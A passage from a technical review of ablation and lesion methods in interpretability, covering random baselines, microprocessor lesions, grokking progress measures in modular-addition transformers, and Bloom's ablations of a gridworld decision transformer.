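Here $p_i$ is the group's rank on a scale from 0 to 1, with low values for the most damaging groups. A group that ranks as the most damaging has $p = 0.025$ and adds 3.7 to the sum, while one in the middle adds about 0.7. Groups no different from random ones give an average $F$ of 0.98. A separate effect measure compares the size of the damage by averaging $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is the damage from a group and $\mu$ is the average damage from its random counterparts. A value of 1 means no difference.

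The two summaries can conflict. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one way of forming the groups gave an $F$ of 1.50 for importance but an effect measure of only 0.68. An unusually large number of groups ranked near the top, but removing the typical group did less damage than removing a random one. Reporting only the best groups would give the impression that the whole network was modular.

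The class-based measure of coherence gives an even stronger reason to use the random baseline. In the main experiments, its effect measure was below 1 for every network and every way of forming groups, so removing one of these groups tended to affect the classes more evenly than removing random units. Without the random groups for comparison, an experimenter could easily have seen that removing a group harmed the classification of sevens more than that of ones, and reported that the group was specialised for sevens.

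Groups formed this way may also consist largely of duplicates, since duplicates have similar connections and activity. Such a group could seem important only because it contains every copy. Hod and colleagues doubt that this explains all their results, because groups formed from activity, which should capture duplicates better, were not reliably more important than groups formed from connections.

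Random ablation is a weak baseline when most units are idle. One of Norton's Pong agents with fixed convolutional layers had 5 active units out of 64. About two-thirds of random groups of five would contain none of the active units, so removing them would do almost no damage. Removing the five active units reduced the score to −21, which Norton equates with random play. This shows that the active units are necessary, but not what any of them does. In trained agents with all 64 units active, the same test removes the whole layer, which would disable almost any network.

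Testing whether a component is specific to one behaviour requires a comparison with another, equally demanding behaviour. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) makes this comparison in a transformer trained to solve number puzzles, using 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit left. Mean ablation of the neurons associated with one cell lowered the probability of the correct digit there by 0.59, while the model's score for the correct digit in the other cell rose slightly. General damage can't explain this result, because both decisions came from the same board and the same run of the damaged network.

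Research on control agents in these years also used random comparisons, though for a different purpose. *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages* (2019) compared selected subnetworks with random ones on cart-pole and two other control tasks, and the selected ones performed better. But the experiment trained the subnetworks after pruning, so it shows which subnetworks learn well, and these may not be the parts a finished policy relies on.

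### Single lesions in a microprocessor

Comparison with random groups helps experimenters avoid mistaking general damage for a special role, but it doesn't prevent them from misinterpreting a real, specific effect. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed how such misinterpretation can happen by applying lesion methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, whose workings engineers understand completely. In a simulation, they removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

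Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each stopped one or two games. Some were necessary for only one game, so one might call them Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions such as adding binary digits. A game presumably fails if it needs the missing function to start, and a fourth game might need that function too.

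The lesions were clean and complete, and their effects were real, but it would be a mistake to describe a transistor's function by the name of the game that fails without it. An effect is specific only relative to the other behaviours the experimenter tested. Jonas and Kording add that the lesions could have been more informative if the chip could have been made to repeat a single operation. Similarly, an experimenter studying an agent will learn more from a narrow behaviour than from the agent's score on a whole game.

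### One neuron and its connection to itself

Fakhar and Hilgetag took up this criticism using the evolved Space Invaders network described earlier. They lesioned each neuron and each of the 51 connections separately, then lesioned them in about 70,000 combinations.

In this network, removing all of neuron 0 did almost no harm, but removing only its connection to itself was very damaging, even though the larger lesion includes the smaller one. Damage therefore does not simply add up. The result makes sense because neuron 0 is the output for "no action", and the agent does nothing when that output is the most active.

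One of the inputs, labelled −4, strongly excites neuron 0. The more active this neuron is, the more it inhibits itself, which normally keeps its activity below that of neuron 4, the output for a more useful action. The table shows the effects of different lesions.

| What the experimenter removes | Activity of neuron 0 | Effect on play |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | excited by −4, held down by itself | normal |
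| Self-connection only | excited by −4, not held down | agent often freezes |
| Connection from −4 only | little excitation | almost none |
| Both connections | little excitation | play recovers |
| Neuron 0 with all its connections | no input | almost none |

The self-connection cancels a harmful effect of the connection from −4. Removing only the self-connection is therefore harmful, but the network no longer needs it if the connection from −4 is removed too. Fakhar and Hilgetag note that evolution could have deleted the connection from −4 but instead added another connection to cancel it.

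In the Space Invaders network, removing two connections did less damage than removing one of them. Neuroscientists call such cases paradoxical lesion effects. The best known is the Sprague effect, first described in cats, in which a second lesion partly or completely reverses the deficit caused by a first. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found the opposite in its classifiers, where removing two units together did more damage than the two separate removals combined, as expected if each unit could partly compensate for the other. Single lesions can therefore overstate a part's importance as well as understate it.

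Lesioning in combinations changed the ranking of both neurons and connections. With single lesions, inputs −1 and −9 seemed to be the most important neurons. Shapley values, which average over many combinations of lesions, ranked neuron 0 first and gave input −4 a negative value. Among the connections, neuron 0's connection to itself ranked high under both methods. The connection from −4 seemed unimportant with single lesions but had a large negative Shapley value, because the agent tends to freeze when that connection is intact and the self-connection is missing.

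The mechanism explains the ranks of the two connections well, but it is less clear why neuron 0 itself ranks first. Lesioning the whole neuron removes the self-connection and the harmful input together, so the benefit of restoring it can't be protection against that input. Its high value must come from some other effect in networks that are already damaged. The single lesion correctly showed that the intact agent hardly needs neuron 0.

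Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between neurons' activities. Lesions that changed these correlations more also reduced the score more, but the changes were unrelated to the Shapley values. The agreement between the two single-lesion measurements does not confirm the single-lesion ranking, because they can agree even if neither shows how the parts interact.

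Fakhar and Hilgetag studied a single network, the best of 32 that they evolved using a process that favoured few connections. Networks trained with gradients may contain more or fewer arrangements of this kind. Meyes and colleagues found that some ablations increased their agents' returns, and suggested that units may compete with one another. They didn't then ablate the competing units in pairs, which is how Fakhar and Hilgetag traced the effect in their network to two connections.

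## Excluded loss and restricted loss, January 2023

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) first worked out the algorithm that a small transformer used to add numbers, then removed that algorithm from the network's output. Excluded loss measures how well the rest performed. Fakhar and Hilgetag worked in the opposite order, starting with lesions and using them to find an explanation. The transformer was not an agent and was trained without reward, but the experimenters knew exactly what they were removing, which is rare in work on agents.

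### Adding modulo 113

In addition modulo 113, the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112, $a$ and $b$, followed by an equals sign. It outputs a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over many pairs. It is 0 if the network always gives the correct answer a probability of 1, and $\ln 113 \approx 4.73$ if it gives all 113 answers the same probability.

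The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. They applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so weights stay large only if they reduce the loss.

The network soon answered every training pair correctly but failed on most of the test pairs, because it had memorised the training pairs without learning to add. Its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

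### Five waves

The network learned to add by rotating. The numbers 0 to 112 can be pictured as equally spaced points on a circle. Adding $b$ to $a$ means moving $b$ places round from $a$, and the count returns to 0 after 112. The network represents each point by the cosine and sine of its angle. It uses several circles at once, each with its own frequency $k$, and a step of 1 on that circle is a turn through the angle $w_k = 2\pi k/113$.

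The calculation has four steps:

1. The embedding, a table that converts each input into a list of numbers, supplies the cosine and sine of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer multiply these together to obtain the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$. The new cosine, for example, is the product of the two old cosines minus the product of the two old sines.
3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights combine these values into $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer.
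4. The output weights also add up the waves from the different frequencies:

$$\text{logit}_c(a,b) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the strength of each wave. The network relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies ($k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. This formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits.

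A single wave would give the correct answer the highest score, but only narrowly. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves puts it far below the correct one. The other frequencies do the same to other wrong answers that score almost as high.

### The two measures

For any one answer $c$, the logits for all pairs form a table with 113 rows and 113 columns. A Fourier transform rewrites this table as a sum of 12,769 terms, most of them products of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$. Nanda and colleagues separated the terms into three parts:

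$$\text{logits} = \text{constant} + \text{key} + \text{rest}$$

The key part contains 20 terms, four for each key frequency, because the wave in $a$ and the wave in $b$ can each be a sine or a cosine. The two measures are then

$$\text{restricted loss} = \text{loss}(\text{constant} + \text{key})$$

$$\text{excluded loss} = \text{loss on training data}(\text{constant} + \text{rest})$$

Restricted loss tests whether the key frequencies are sufficient, and excluded loss tests whether they are necessary.

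Nanda and colleagues calculated excluded loss on the training pairs because only those pairs can be answered correctly from memory as well as by the general algorithm. Removing the key terms eliminates the general algorithm, which consists entirely of them, but barely changes memorised answers. A memorised answer is a spike in the table, with a high logit at one pair and nothing at its neighbours. A spike contains waves of every frequency, so removing 20 of the 12,769 terms lowers its height by only 0.16 per cent. If the network has memorised all of the roughly 34 training pairs that share an answer, the spikes partly line up with the key waves, but each still loses only about 3 per cent.

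The table gives the loss of the fully trained network after several ablations.

| What remains | Loss |
|---|---|
| Everything | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Only key-frequency terms of the logits | $7.24 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Only the ten key directions of MLP activity | $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| All MLP activity except those ten directions | 5.27 |

Keeping only the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the other terms had been slightly harming performance. To get this result, Nanda and colleagues kept 40 terms, a few more than restricted loss keeps. The last two rows come from ablations inside the network. The output weights respond almost entirely to ten directions in the activity of the MLP neurons, a sine and a cosine direction for each key frequency. Removing those directions made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

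Nanda and colleagues also removed each of the 56 frequencies separately. Removing any key frequency raised the loss considerably, and removing any other frequency did no harm. This comparison serves the same purpose as ablating random groups of units, because it shows that the damage depends on which frequency is missing. Four more networks with the same design each used three or four key frequencies, though not the same ones. Removing each network's key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and keeping only those frequencies again improved performance.

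Excluded loss in its original form differs from a lesion because the experimenter edits the logits after the network has computed them. There are no later layers for the edit to disrupt, so the spoofing described earlier can't occur. But editing the logits doesn't reveal which neurons produced them. The Fourier transform also requires the network's output for every pair of inputs, and an agent's observations rarely form such a complete grid. Applying the measure to a policy therefore means ablating components inside the network instead.

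### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues calculated both measures on copies of the network saved throughout training, always using the five frequencies they had found in the finished network. They divided training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
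| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

The second phase is the most informative because the ordinary losses hardly change during it. An invented example shows how excluded loss can rise while the training loss stays flat. Suppose that, on a training pair, the correct answer's logit exceeds each of the others by 10. At first this lead comes entirely from memory. Later, 4 comes from memory and 6 from the waves. The training loss is about 0.005 both times, since the total lead is unchanged. Excluded loss depends only on the lead from memory, so it rises from 0.005 to 1.12. Restricted loss depends only on the lead from the waves, so it falls from 4.73 to 0.25.

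During the second phase, the waves already push the output towards the correct answer on unseen pairs, but the memorising parts of the network interfere with them. Calculating restricted loss removes most of this interference, so restricted loss falls before test loss does. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies in the partly trained network, its accuracy also improved. The sudden jump in test accuracy therefore came from the removal of the memorised solution, after the network had built the mechanism for adding.

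Nanda and colleagues attribute both later phases to weight decay, because the rotating algorithm needs smaller weights than a memorised table. The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and dropped sharply during clean-up. In a typical network trained without weight decay, excluded loss never rose and the network never learned to add unseen pairs. All five networks of the same design trained with weight decay had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but their later phases varied in length.

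### Few frequencies, many neurons

Addition in this network is localised to a few frequencies but spread across most of the neurons. The network relies on five key frequencies out of 56. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a formula using a single key frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in activity.

The localisation index $L$ defined for the evolved foragers can measure this difference. If five frequencies contributed equally and the other 51 contributed nothing, $L$ would be 0.43. If 433 neurons contributed equally and the other 79 contributed nothing, it would be 0.02. Both values describe the same network performing the same task. A basis is the set of directions along which an experimenter divides up a network's activity, and localisation in one basis does not imply localisation in another.

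The neurons do, however, form clusters by frequency, and the neurons in a cluster affect the output almost entirely at their own frequency. The cluster for frequency 14 contains 44 neurons. Ablating those 44 together would remove most of one wave and leave the others largely intact. But ablation alone does not reveal which neurons belong to the same cluster, and ablating blocks of neighbouring neurons, as Meyes and colleagues did in their control agents, would probably hit several clusters at once and show only general damage.

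A free choice of basis also makes it easy to produce an empty claim. An experimenter could define a single direction as the network's own final output, and removing that direction would destroy the behaviour of any network, however it worked. The Fourier result is more informative because its basis comes from mathematics rather than from the network's output, and because 51 of the 56 frequencies did not matter.

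Using few frequencies may even conflict with using few neurons. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which tends to make many weights zero, none of the networks learned to add unseen pairs. They speculate that this is because the penalty favours using few neurons, while the rotating algorithm needs to spread its waves over many.

The other main limit of excluded loss is that it requires a hypothesis about the mechanism. Nanda and colleagues had to analyse the finished network before they knew which terms to remove. They also describe a version that doesn't require the key frequencies. It calculates the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and takes the highest value. The curves were similar, but this version still assumes that the network computes with waves. In early 2023, researchers proposed using excluded loss on a gridworld agent,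 but there is no comparable formula to start from for that agent.

### From addition to other groups

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested the approach on a wider family of tasks based on mathematical groups. A group is a set of operations in which doing one operation and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Their main example was $S_5$, the group of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Modular addition belongs to the same family of tasks, with rotations as the operations.

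The network turned each operation into a matrix, multiplied the two matrices, and compared the product with the matrix for each possible answer. A consistent way of assigning matrices to operations is called a representation. Each group has a fixed list of basic representations, which play the same part here as the frequencies do for addition. The main network used two of them, the sign representation and the standard representation. The sign representation is +1 if the rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The standard representation uses four-by-four matrices.

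Chughtai and colleagues applied both measures to the network's 128 hidden neurons instead of the logits. For restricted loss, they kept only the activity that encodes the product of the two matrices, which takes up 17 of the 128 dimensions (16 for the standard representation and one for the sign). For excluded loss, they removed only that activity and again used the training data. The same three phases appeared but took much longer. The network memorised the training data in about 2,000 epochs, circuit formation lasted until epoch 87,000, and clean-up lasted until epoch 120,000.

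The standard representation mattered far more than the sign representation. The intact network had a loss of $2.38 \times 10^{-6}$. Removing the standard representation's product raised it to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, while removing the sign representation's product raised it to 0.0009. The second loss is almost 400 times the intact loss, but a network with a loss of 0.0009 typically gives the correct answer a probability of about 99.9 per cent. When the intact loss is this close to zero, the ratio of losses can make a part seem essential even though removing it hardly changes the network's answers.

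Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups and two architectures, with four networks for each combination. Average excluded loss always ended up worse than guessing. In one case it reached 292, whereas guessing evenly among that group's 720 operations would give 6.6. A loss this high means the damaged network was giving wrong answers with extreme confidence. Excluded loss has no upper limit, so once it is worse than guessing, a higher value is not evidence of greater localisation.

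Restricted loss gave less consistent results. Transformers trained on $S_5$ did better with only the key parts, with an average restricted loss of $4.4 \times 10^{-9}$ compared with a test loss of $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$. But for transformers trained to add modulo 118, restricted loss averaged 0.255, compared with a test loss of $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$. The identified parts were necessary in every setting but not always sufficient to match the intact network. These are averages over four networks, so one network with an overlooked representation could account for much of the difference.

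Across 50 networks trained on $S_5$ from different random starting points, both the number and the choice of representations varied. An experimenter therefore has to identify the key parts of each network separately. An experimenter who applied one network's list to another could remove parts that the second network doesn't use, and wrongly conclude that it had not learned the general algorithm.

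### Advance warning

In the addition network, excluded loss began to rise about 8,000 epochs before test loss dropped, so a similar measure might warn of a new ability before it appears. Nanda and colleagues call their quantities progress measures, but say they have no theory to predict when an ability will appear.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. A warning that requires the finished network comes too late for that network, but it could still help with the next one. Someone who had analysed one addition network could monitor another during training by tracking the highest excluded loss over all 56 frequencies, but only if the new network learns the same kind of algorithm.

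Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, object that measures based on Fourier transforms are often too complex to be practical. They propose a simpler one, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers:

$$\text{MED} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=0}^{p-1}\left\|\phi(i+1) - \phi(i)\right\|$$

Here $\phi(i)$ is the embedding of the number $i$, $p$ is the modulus (113 in the network above), and $\phi(p)$ means $\phi(0)$. Calculating it requires no test data or knowledge of the key frequencies. According to Gu and colleagues, it changes almost exactly in step with test loss, so it is a convenient substitute for test loss but gives no advance warning of changes in it.

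Their explanation, that training brings the embeddings of neighbouring numbers closer together, also fits poorly with the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed. On the circle with frequency 52, consecutive numbers are 166 degrees apart, almost opposite each other. At four of the five key frequencies, they are further apart than two random points on the circle typically are. In such a network, a fall in the average distance between neighbours would have to come mostly from weight decay shrinking all the embeddings, which would also reduce the sum of the squared weights.

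*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) tests advance warning more directly. Its network has to decide whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity (both odd or both even). The correct answers form a checkerboard in a table of all 2,304 pairs, so the pattern that represents the rule is known. Restricted loss is computed from only the average output and the checkerboard part of the output, and excluded loss is computed with the checkerboard part removed.

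In the four networks examined, restricted loss stayed near chance level for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did. Excluded loss kept falling and rose again only around the time the network generalised. The checkerboard pattern was also almost absent from the last hidden layer until then. The measures may therefore have been accurate in showing almost no trace of the rule, but they would have given very little warning of generalisation.

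Lin and Wang found an earlier signal by raising or lowering the weight decay for 500 epochs, restoring it, and recording how much sooner or later the network generalised. Early in the plateau, the size of the change had no consistent effect. Starting about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90 per cent, larger increases consistently made the network generalise sooner, and larger decreases delayed it more. However, an experimenter can detect this early change in the network only after continuing each altered run until it generalises, and mapping the signal for one network took 3,310 additional runs.

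Lin and Wang also selected networks with a long plateau followed by a sharp improvement. Only 105 of the 1,000 they trained on this task met their criteria. The criteria excluded networks that improve gradually, in which restricted loss might give earlier warning.

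## Ablating a gridworld decision transformer, early 2023

In early 2023, Joseph Bloom ablated a transformer as shallow as the addition network. It moved through a small grid one step at a time, whereas the addition network gave a single answer. *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (Bloom, 2023) reports three cases in which removing one component made one behaviour disappear. Bloom did the work as the final project of a training course, at Paul Colognese's suggestion, and described it as a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence.

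### From a PPO agent to an imitator

The task was Dynamic Obstacles, from a library of grid worlds called Minigrid. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. It has to reach a green square, which is always in the same corner, while blue balls move about at random. Reaching the square earns a reward of up to 1, with less for slower arrivals. Walking into a wall or a ball earns −1 and ends the episode. If time runs out first, the agent gets 0.

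Bloom first trained an agent with PPO until it solved the task well, and saved the episodes it played during training, including early crashes as well as later successes. He then trained decision transformers on these episodes, varying the number of layers, heads and recorded time steps. The most reliable one had a single layer, two attention heads and a residual stream of 128 numbers, and took in only the current time step.

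In 500 simulated episodes at each starting value of the reward-to-go (RTG), Bloom's network failed fairly reliably at −1, usually survived without reaching the goal at 0, and usually succeeded near 1. It was poor at matching RTGs in between. At an RTG of 0.3, it tended to earn closer to 0.8, a reward much more common in the recordings. Bloom therefore concentrated on RTGs of −1, 0 and 0.90, using 0.90 for success because discounting keeps the reward below 1.

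| Behaviour | RTG −1 | RTG 0 | RTG 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids walls | yes | yes | yes |
| Avoids obstacles | no | yes | yes |
| Avoids the goal | yes | yes | no |

Walking into a wall would also have earned −1, but the network appeared not to use that option.

The network receives two items, the RTG and the observation, and predicts the action from the residual stream at the observation's position. Only the attention heads can move information between positions, so any difference in the agent's behaviour between RTGs of −1 and 0.90 must depend on at least one of the two heads, regardless of training. Removing both heads would stop the RTG from affecting the action in any network with this design. The ablations could still show whether both heads contributed to each behaviour or each head was responsible for different ones.

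### Removing one component at a time

Bloom ablated Head 0, Head 1 and the MLP layer one at a time, replacing each component's output with its mean, and looked at the action probabilities in particular situations. Zero ablation gave similar results, so the choice of replacement value probably doesn't explain them.

| Component removed | Situation | Probability of "forward", intact | After ablation |
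|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | goal ahead, approached from above, RTG −1 | about 0 | 0.48 |
| Head 1 | obstacle ahead, RTG 0.9 | about 0 | 0.90 |
| MLP layer | goal ahead, approached from the left, RTG −1 | about 0 | 0.88 |

Removing Head 0 had a weaker effect than the other two ablations. The agent became much more likely to enter the goal, but it was still slightly more likely to turn away than to enter, with probabilities of 0.24 for turning right and 0.28 for turning left.

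According to Bloom, both heads suppressed forward movement. Head 0 kept the agent from entering the goal from above at RTG −1 and 0, but did not push it in at positive RTG. Head 1 kept it from hitting obstacles at RTG 0 and above, but did not push it into them at −1. The tendency to move forward came mainly from the observation.

If removing each head disrupted its own behaviour but not the other's, that would be a double dissociation. The heads make good controls for each other because they have the same design and are in the same layer. But Bloom's worked examples cover only cases where a behaviour failed, and they compare goal avoidance at an RTG of −1 with obstacle avoidance at 0.9. An RTG of 0 would allow a cleaner test, because the intact agent avoids both the goal and obstacles there. An experimenter could remove each head in turn and measure both behaviours at that RTG over many observations.

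Avoiding the goal was also two behaviours in this network. Head 0 mattered when the agent came from above, and the MLP mattered when it came from the left. A plausible reason is that the goal is in a corner, so an agent entering from above has a wall on its left, while one entering from the left has a wall on its right. The network has a separate weight for every square of its view, so it need not treat these mirror images alike.

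The MLP can't have produced this behaviour alone, because it receives information about the RTG only through the heads. Head 0 did not seem to hold the agent back when it approached from the left. Either Head 1 supplied the information, or both heads did and the MLP needed only one of them. Removing the two heads separately and then together would distinguish these cases.

### Wall avoidance in the input weights

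Avoiding walls depended mainly on the state embedding, the weights that convert the observation into the network's first residual-stream values. This is partly because of how Minigrid represents a square. The agent sees a 7-by-7 area, and each square has three numbers, for the type of object, its colour and its condition (such as whether a door is open). The condition number is always 0 in this task, which has no doors.

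Bloom fed these numbers directly into the network, which multiplies them by weights as if they were amounts. A goal (object number 8) was therefore a larger input than an obstacle (object number 6), even though the numbers are only labels.

To measure the effect on the agent's choice, he used the difference between the logits for "forward" and "right". A single logit means little by itself, because adding the same amount to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. Bloom had removed the normalisation steps that transformers usually contain, so the difference is a plain sum of contributions from the state embedding, the two heads and the MLP. For the square directly ahead, the state embedding contributes

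$$0.27 \times \text{object number} - 0.742 \times \text{colour number}$$

| Square ahead | Object number | Colour number | Contribution to forward over right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.136 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

The wall gets a strongly negative value because its colour, grey, happens to have the highest number. Compared with an empty square, a wall cuts the odds of moving forward rather than turning right by a factor of about 31. The goal roughly triples those odds, and an obstacle hardly changes them. This calculation is rough because it uses only two of the 147 numbers in the observation, and many of the other squares also have sizeable weights.

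The same encoding explains a fault in earlier versions of the network, which avoided the goal as well as the obstacles. If a negative weight on the object number discourages the agent from entering a square with a 6, it discourages the agent even more from entering one with an 8. Bloom corrected the fault by showing the network the last step of each episode more often. One-hot encoding would have avoided the problem by giving each type of object its own weight and its own input, set to 1 when the object is present and 0 otherwise.

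However, the encoding can't fully explain why the state embedding handles walls but not obstacles. A colour weight of −1 instead of −0.742 would give obstacles a value of −0.38 and still leave the goal at 1.16, so these two inputs could have discouraged both walls and obstacles. The table of behaviours suggests another reason, which is that the agent avoids walls at every RTG, so a fixed response to the observation is enough. It has to avoid obstacles at RTGs of 0 and 0.90 but not at −1, and the state embedding has no access to the RTG. Bloom likewise said, in reply to a comment on the post, that some behaviours don't depend on the RTG and that the observation can encourage them directly. He also reported that a better encoding gave mostly similar results that were a little easier to interpret.

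### How Head 1 stops the agent at obstacles

An attention head first divides its attention between the available positions, using weights called the QK circuit (for "query" and "key"). It then copies information from those positions, and the OV circuit ("output" and "value") determines how that information affects the output. When Head 1 updates the observation's position, it can attend to the RTG or to the observation.

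Bloom explained obstacle avoidance at positive RTG in three steps:

1. When the square ahead isn't empty, the QK circuit reduces attention to the RTG. Attention always adds up to 1, so the head attends more to the observation.
2. The OV circuit converts a high object number in the square ahead into a lower logit for "forward".
3. Information copied from the RTG would have encouraged the agent to move forward, so attending to it less removes some of that push.

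The weights he reports for the square ahead allow a comparison between objects. In the QK circuit, the weights are −0.244 for the object number and −0.217 for the colour number. In the OV circuit, they are −0.864 and 0.168. Multiplying these weights by each object's numbers gives the values below. The last column assumes that the head attends only to the observation.

| Square ahead | Effect on attention to the RTG | Effect on the "forward" logit |
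|---|---|---|
| Empty | −0.24 | −0.86 |
| Wall | −1.57 | −0.89 |
| Obstacle | −1.90 | −4.85 |
| Goal | −2.17 | −6.74 |

The information the head copies from the observation barely distinguishes a wall from an empty square, but it strongly discourages moving towards an obstacle. The state embedding has the opposite pattern, with a large effect for walls and almost none for obstacles. The weights therefore support the split between the head and the embedding that the ablations suggested, and Bloom got this evidence without ablating anything.

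These weights don't fully explain the agent's behaviour. The goal has a higher object number than an obstacle, so Head 1 should discourage the agent even more strongly from entering it, yet at an RTG of 0.90 the agent does. Other parts of the view must account for this. The goal is always green and always in the corner, so the network can also recognise it by colour and position. Bloom attributed some of what he couldn't explain to such regularities.

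### Total effect and direct effect

In Bloom's network, removing a head also changed what the MLP contributed. The MLP normally amplified the output of the heads, which helped them overcome the strong forward push from the state embedding. The MLP suppressed the forward action less when Bloom removed Head 1 with the agent in front of an obstacle, and when he removed Head 0 with the agent in front of the goal.

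The direct effect of an ablation is the change caused by removing the component's own term from the final sum, with every later component's output held fixed. The total effect also includes the changes in later components. Let $h$ be the head's output, $\bar h$ its mean, $x$ the residual stream that enters the MLP, and $d$ the direction that gives the forward-minus-right difference. For this network,

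$$\text{total effect} = \underbrace{d\cdot(\bar h - h)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{d\cdot\big[\text{MLP}(x - h + \bar h) - \text{MLP}(x)\big]}_{\text{through the MLP}}$$

The difference can be large. In an invented example, the agent faces an obstacle, "left" and "right" have equal logits, and the head's mean output contributes nothing to the difference between those logits.

| Condition | State embedding | Head | MLP | Sum | Probability of "forward" |
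|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 | −2 | −4 | −3 | 0.02 |
| Head removed, MLP output held fixed | 3 | 0 | −4 | −1 | 0.16 |
| Head removed, MLP recomputed | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0.79 |
| MLP removed | 3 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |

The head's direct effect is 2 and its total effect is 5. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, and here the agent would walk into the obstacle. If only the direct effect were removed, the agent would still turn away most of the time.

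Total effects also overlap. Removing the MLP raises the sum by 4, and removing the head raises it by 5. Removing both raises it by only 6, from −3 to 3, rather than by 9, because 3 of the MLP's 4 points depend on the head and count in both ablations. An experimenter who removed only one of the two would therefore locate obstacle avoidance in whichever one they removed. Bloom's result for Head 1 is likewise best read as showing that the head is necessary for stopping at obstacles, but that the MLP contributes part of the effect.

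Amplification makes the total effect larger than the direct effect. If a later component compensated for the missing head, the total effect would be smaller than the direct effect, and ablation could fail to identify a head that normally contributes heavily to the model's output.

### A surprising degree of localisation

A commenter on the post found the ablations "surprisingly clear-cut". They already believed that reinforcement learning produces behaviours triggered by particular contexts, but had not expected "such strong localization". Bloom replied that he hadn't either, although it was easy to think of reasons afterwards. He suggested using something like excluded loss to measure how localised the behaviours were. He saw no strong reason to expect the same in larger models, and said he would be more interested in explaining the effect if it reappeared with a harder task, a bigger model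 and especially a longer context.

The network had only three parts to remove, so one of them was bound to have the largest effect on any given behaviour. The MLP was treated as a single component, and the ablations don't show whether a few of its neurons or nearly all of them kept the agent out of the goal. If each neuron were counted separately, the behaviour might look spread out, as addition did.

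Bloom found his examples by playing the game himself in an interactive program that displayed the network's activity, and looking for revealing situations. This is a good way to find a mechanism, but it can't show how often the mechanism fails. He acknowledged that his approach might not have made counterexamples obvious, and published the program so that others could look for them. An average over thousands of observations would show whether removing Head 1 usually makes the agent hit obstacles or does so only in certain layouts.

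Bloom also adjusted the training to make the network as interpretable as possible. He continued training long after the loss had stopped falling noticeably, so that weight decay would favour a general solution over a memorised one, as it did in the addition network. He found some evidence that the network had performed well long before it became interpretable, so good play may not require this much localisation. He suspected that many networks perform well without such tidy structure. Ablating copies saved at different stages of training would settle the matter, but he had only planned this and not yet done it.

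The commenter's remark concerned behaviours trained by reinforcement learning, but Bloom's network was trained to imitate. It inherited habits from the PPO agent, probably including a preference for moving clockwise around the grid, which both heads and the MLP helped to produce. Goal avoidance is different because a PPO agent receives no RTG and, once trained, gains nothing by staying out of the goal. Head 0's main function therefore existed only because a single network had to imitate failures, timeouts and successes and switch between them. Obstacle avoidance is more likely to be shared by the PPO agent, but Bloom didn't ablate that agent, so the experiment can't show whether the behaviour was localised there too.

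### A larger agent with a memory

In May 2023, Bloom's follow-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, described MemoryDT, a decision transformer that came closer to the conditions he had set. It had three layers with eight heads each, so an experimenter could remove 24 heads and three MLP layers, compared with two heads and one MLP layer in the first network. Its context covered nine time steps instead of one. It used one-hot encoding, with 980 inputs for each observation, and kept the normalisation steps that Bloom had removed from the first network.

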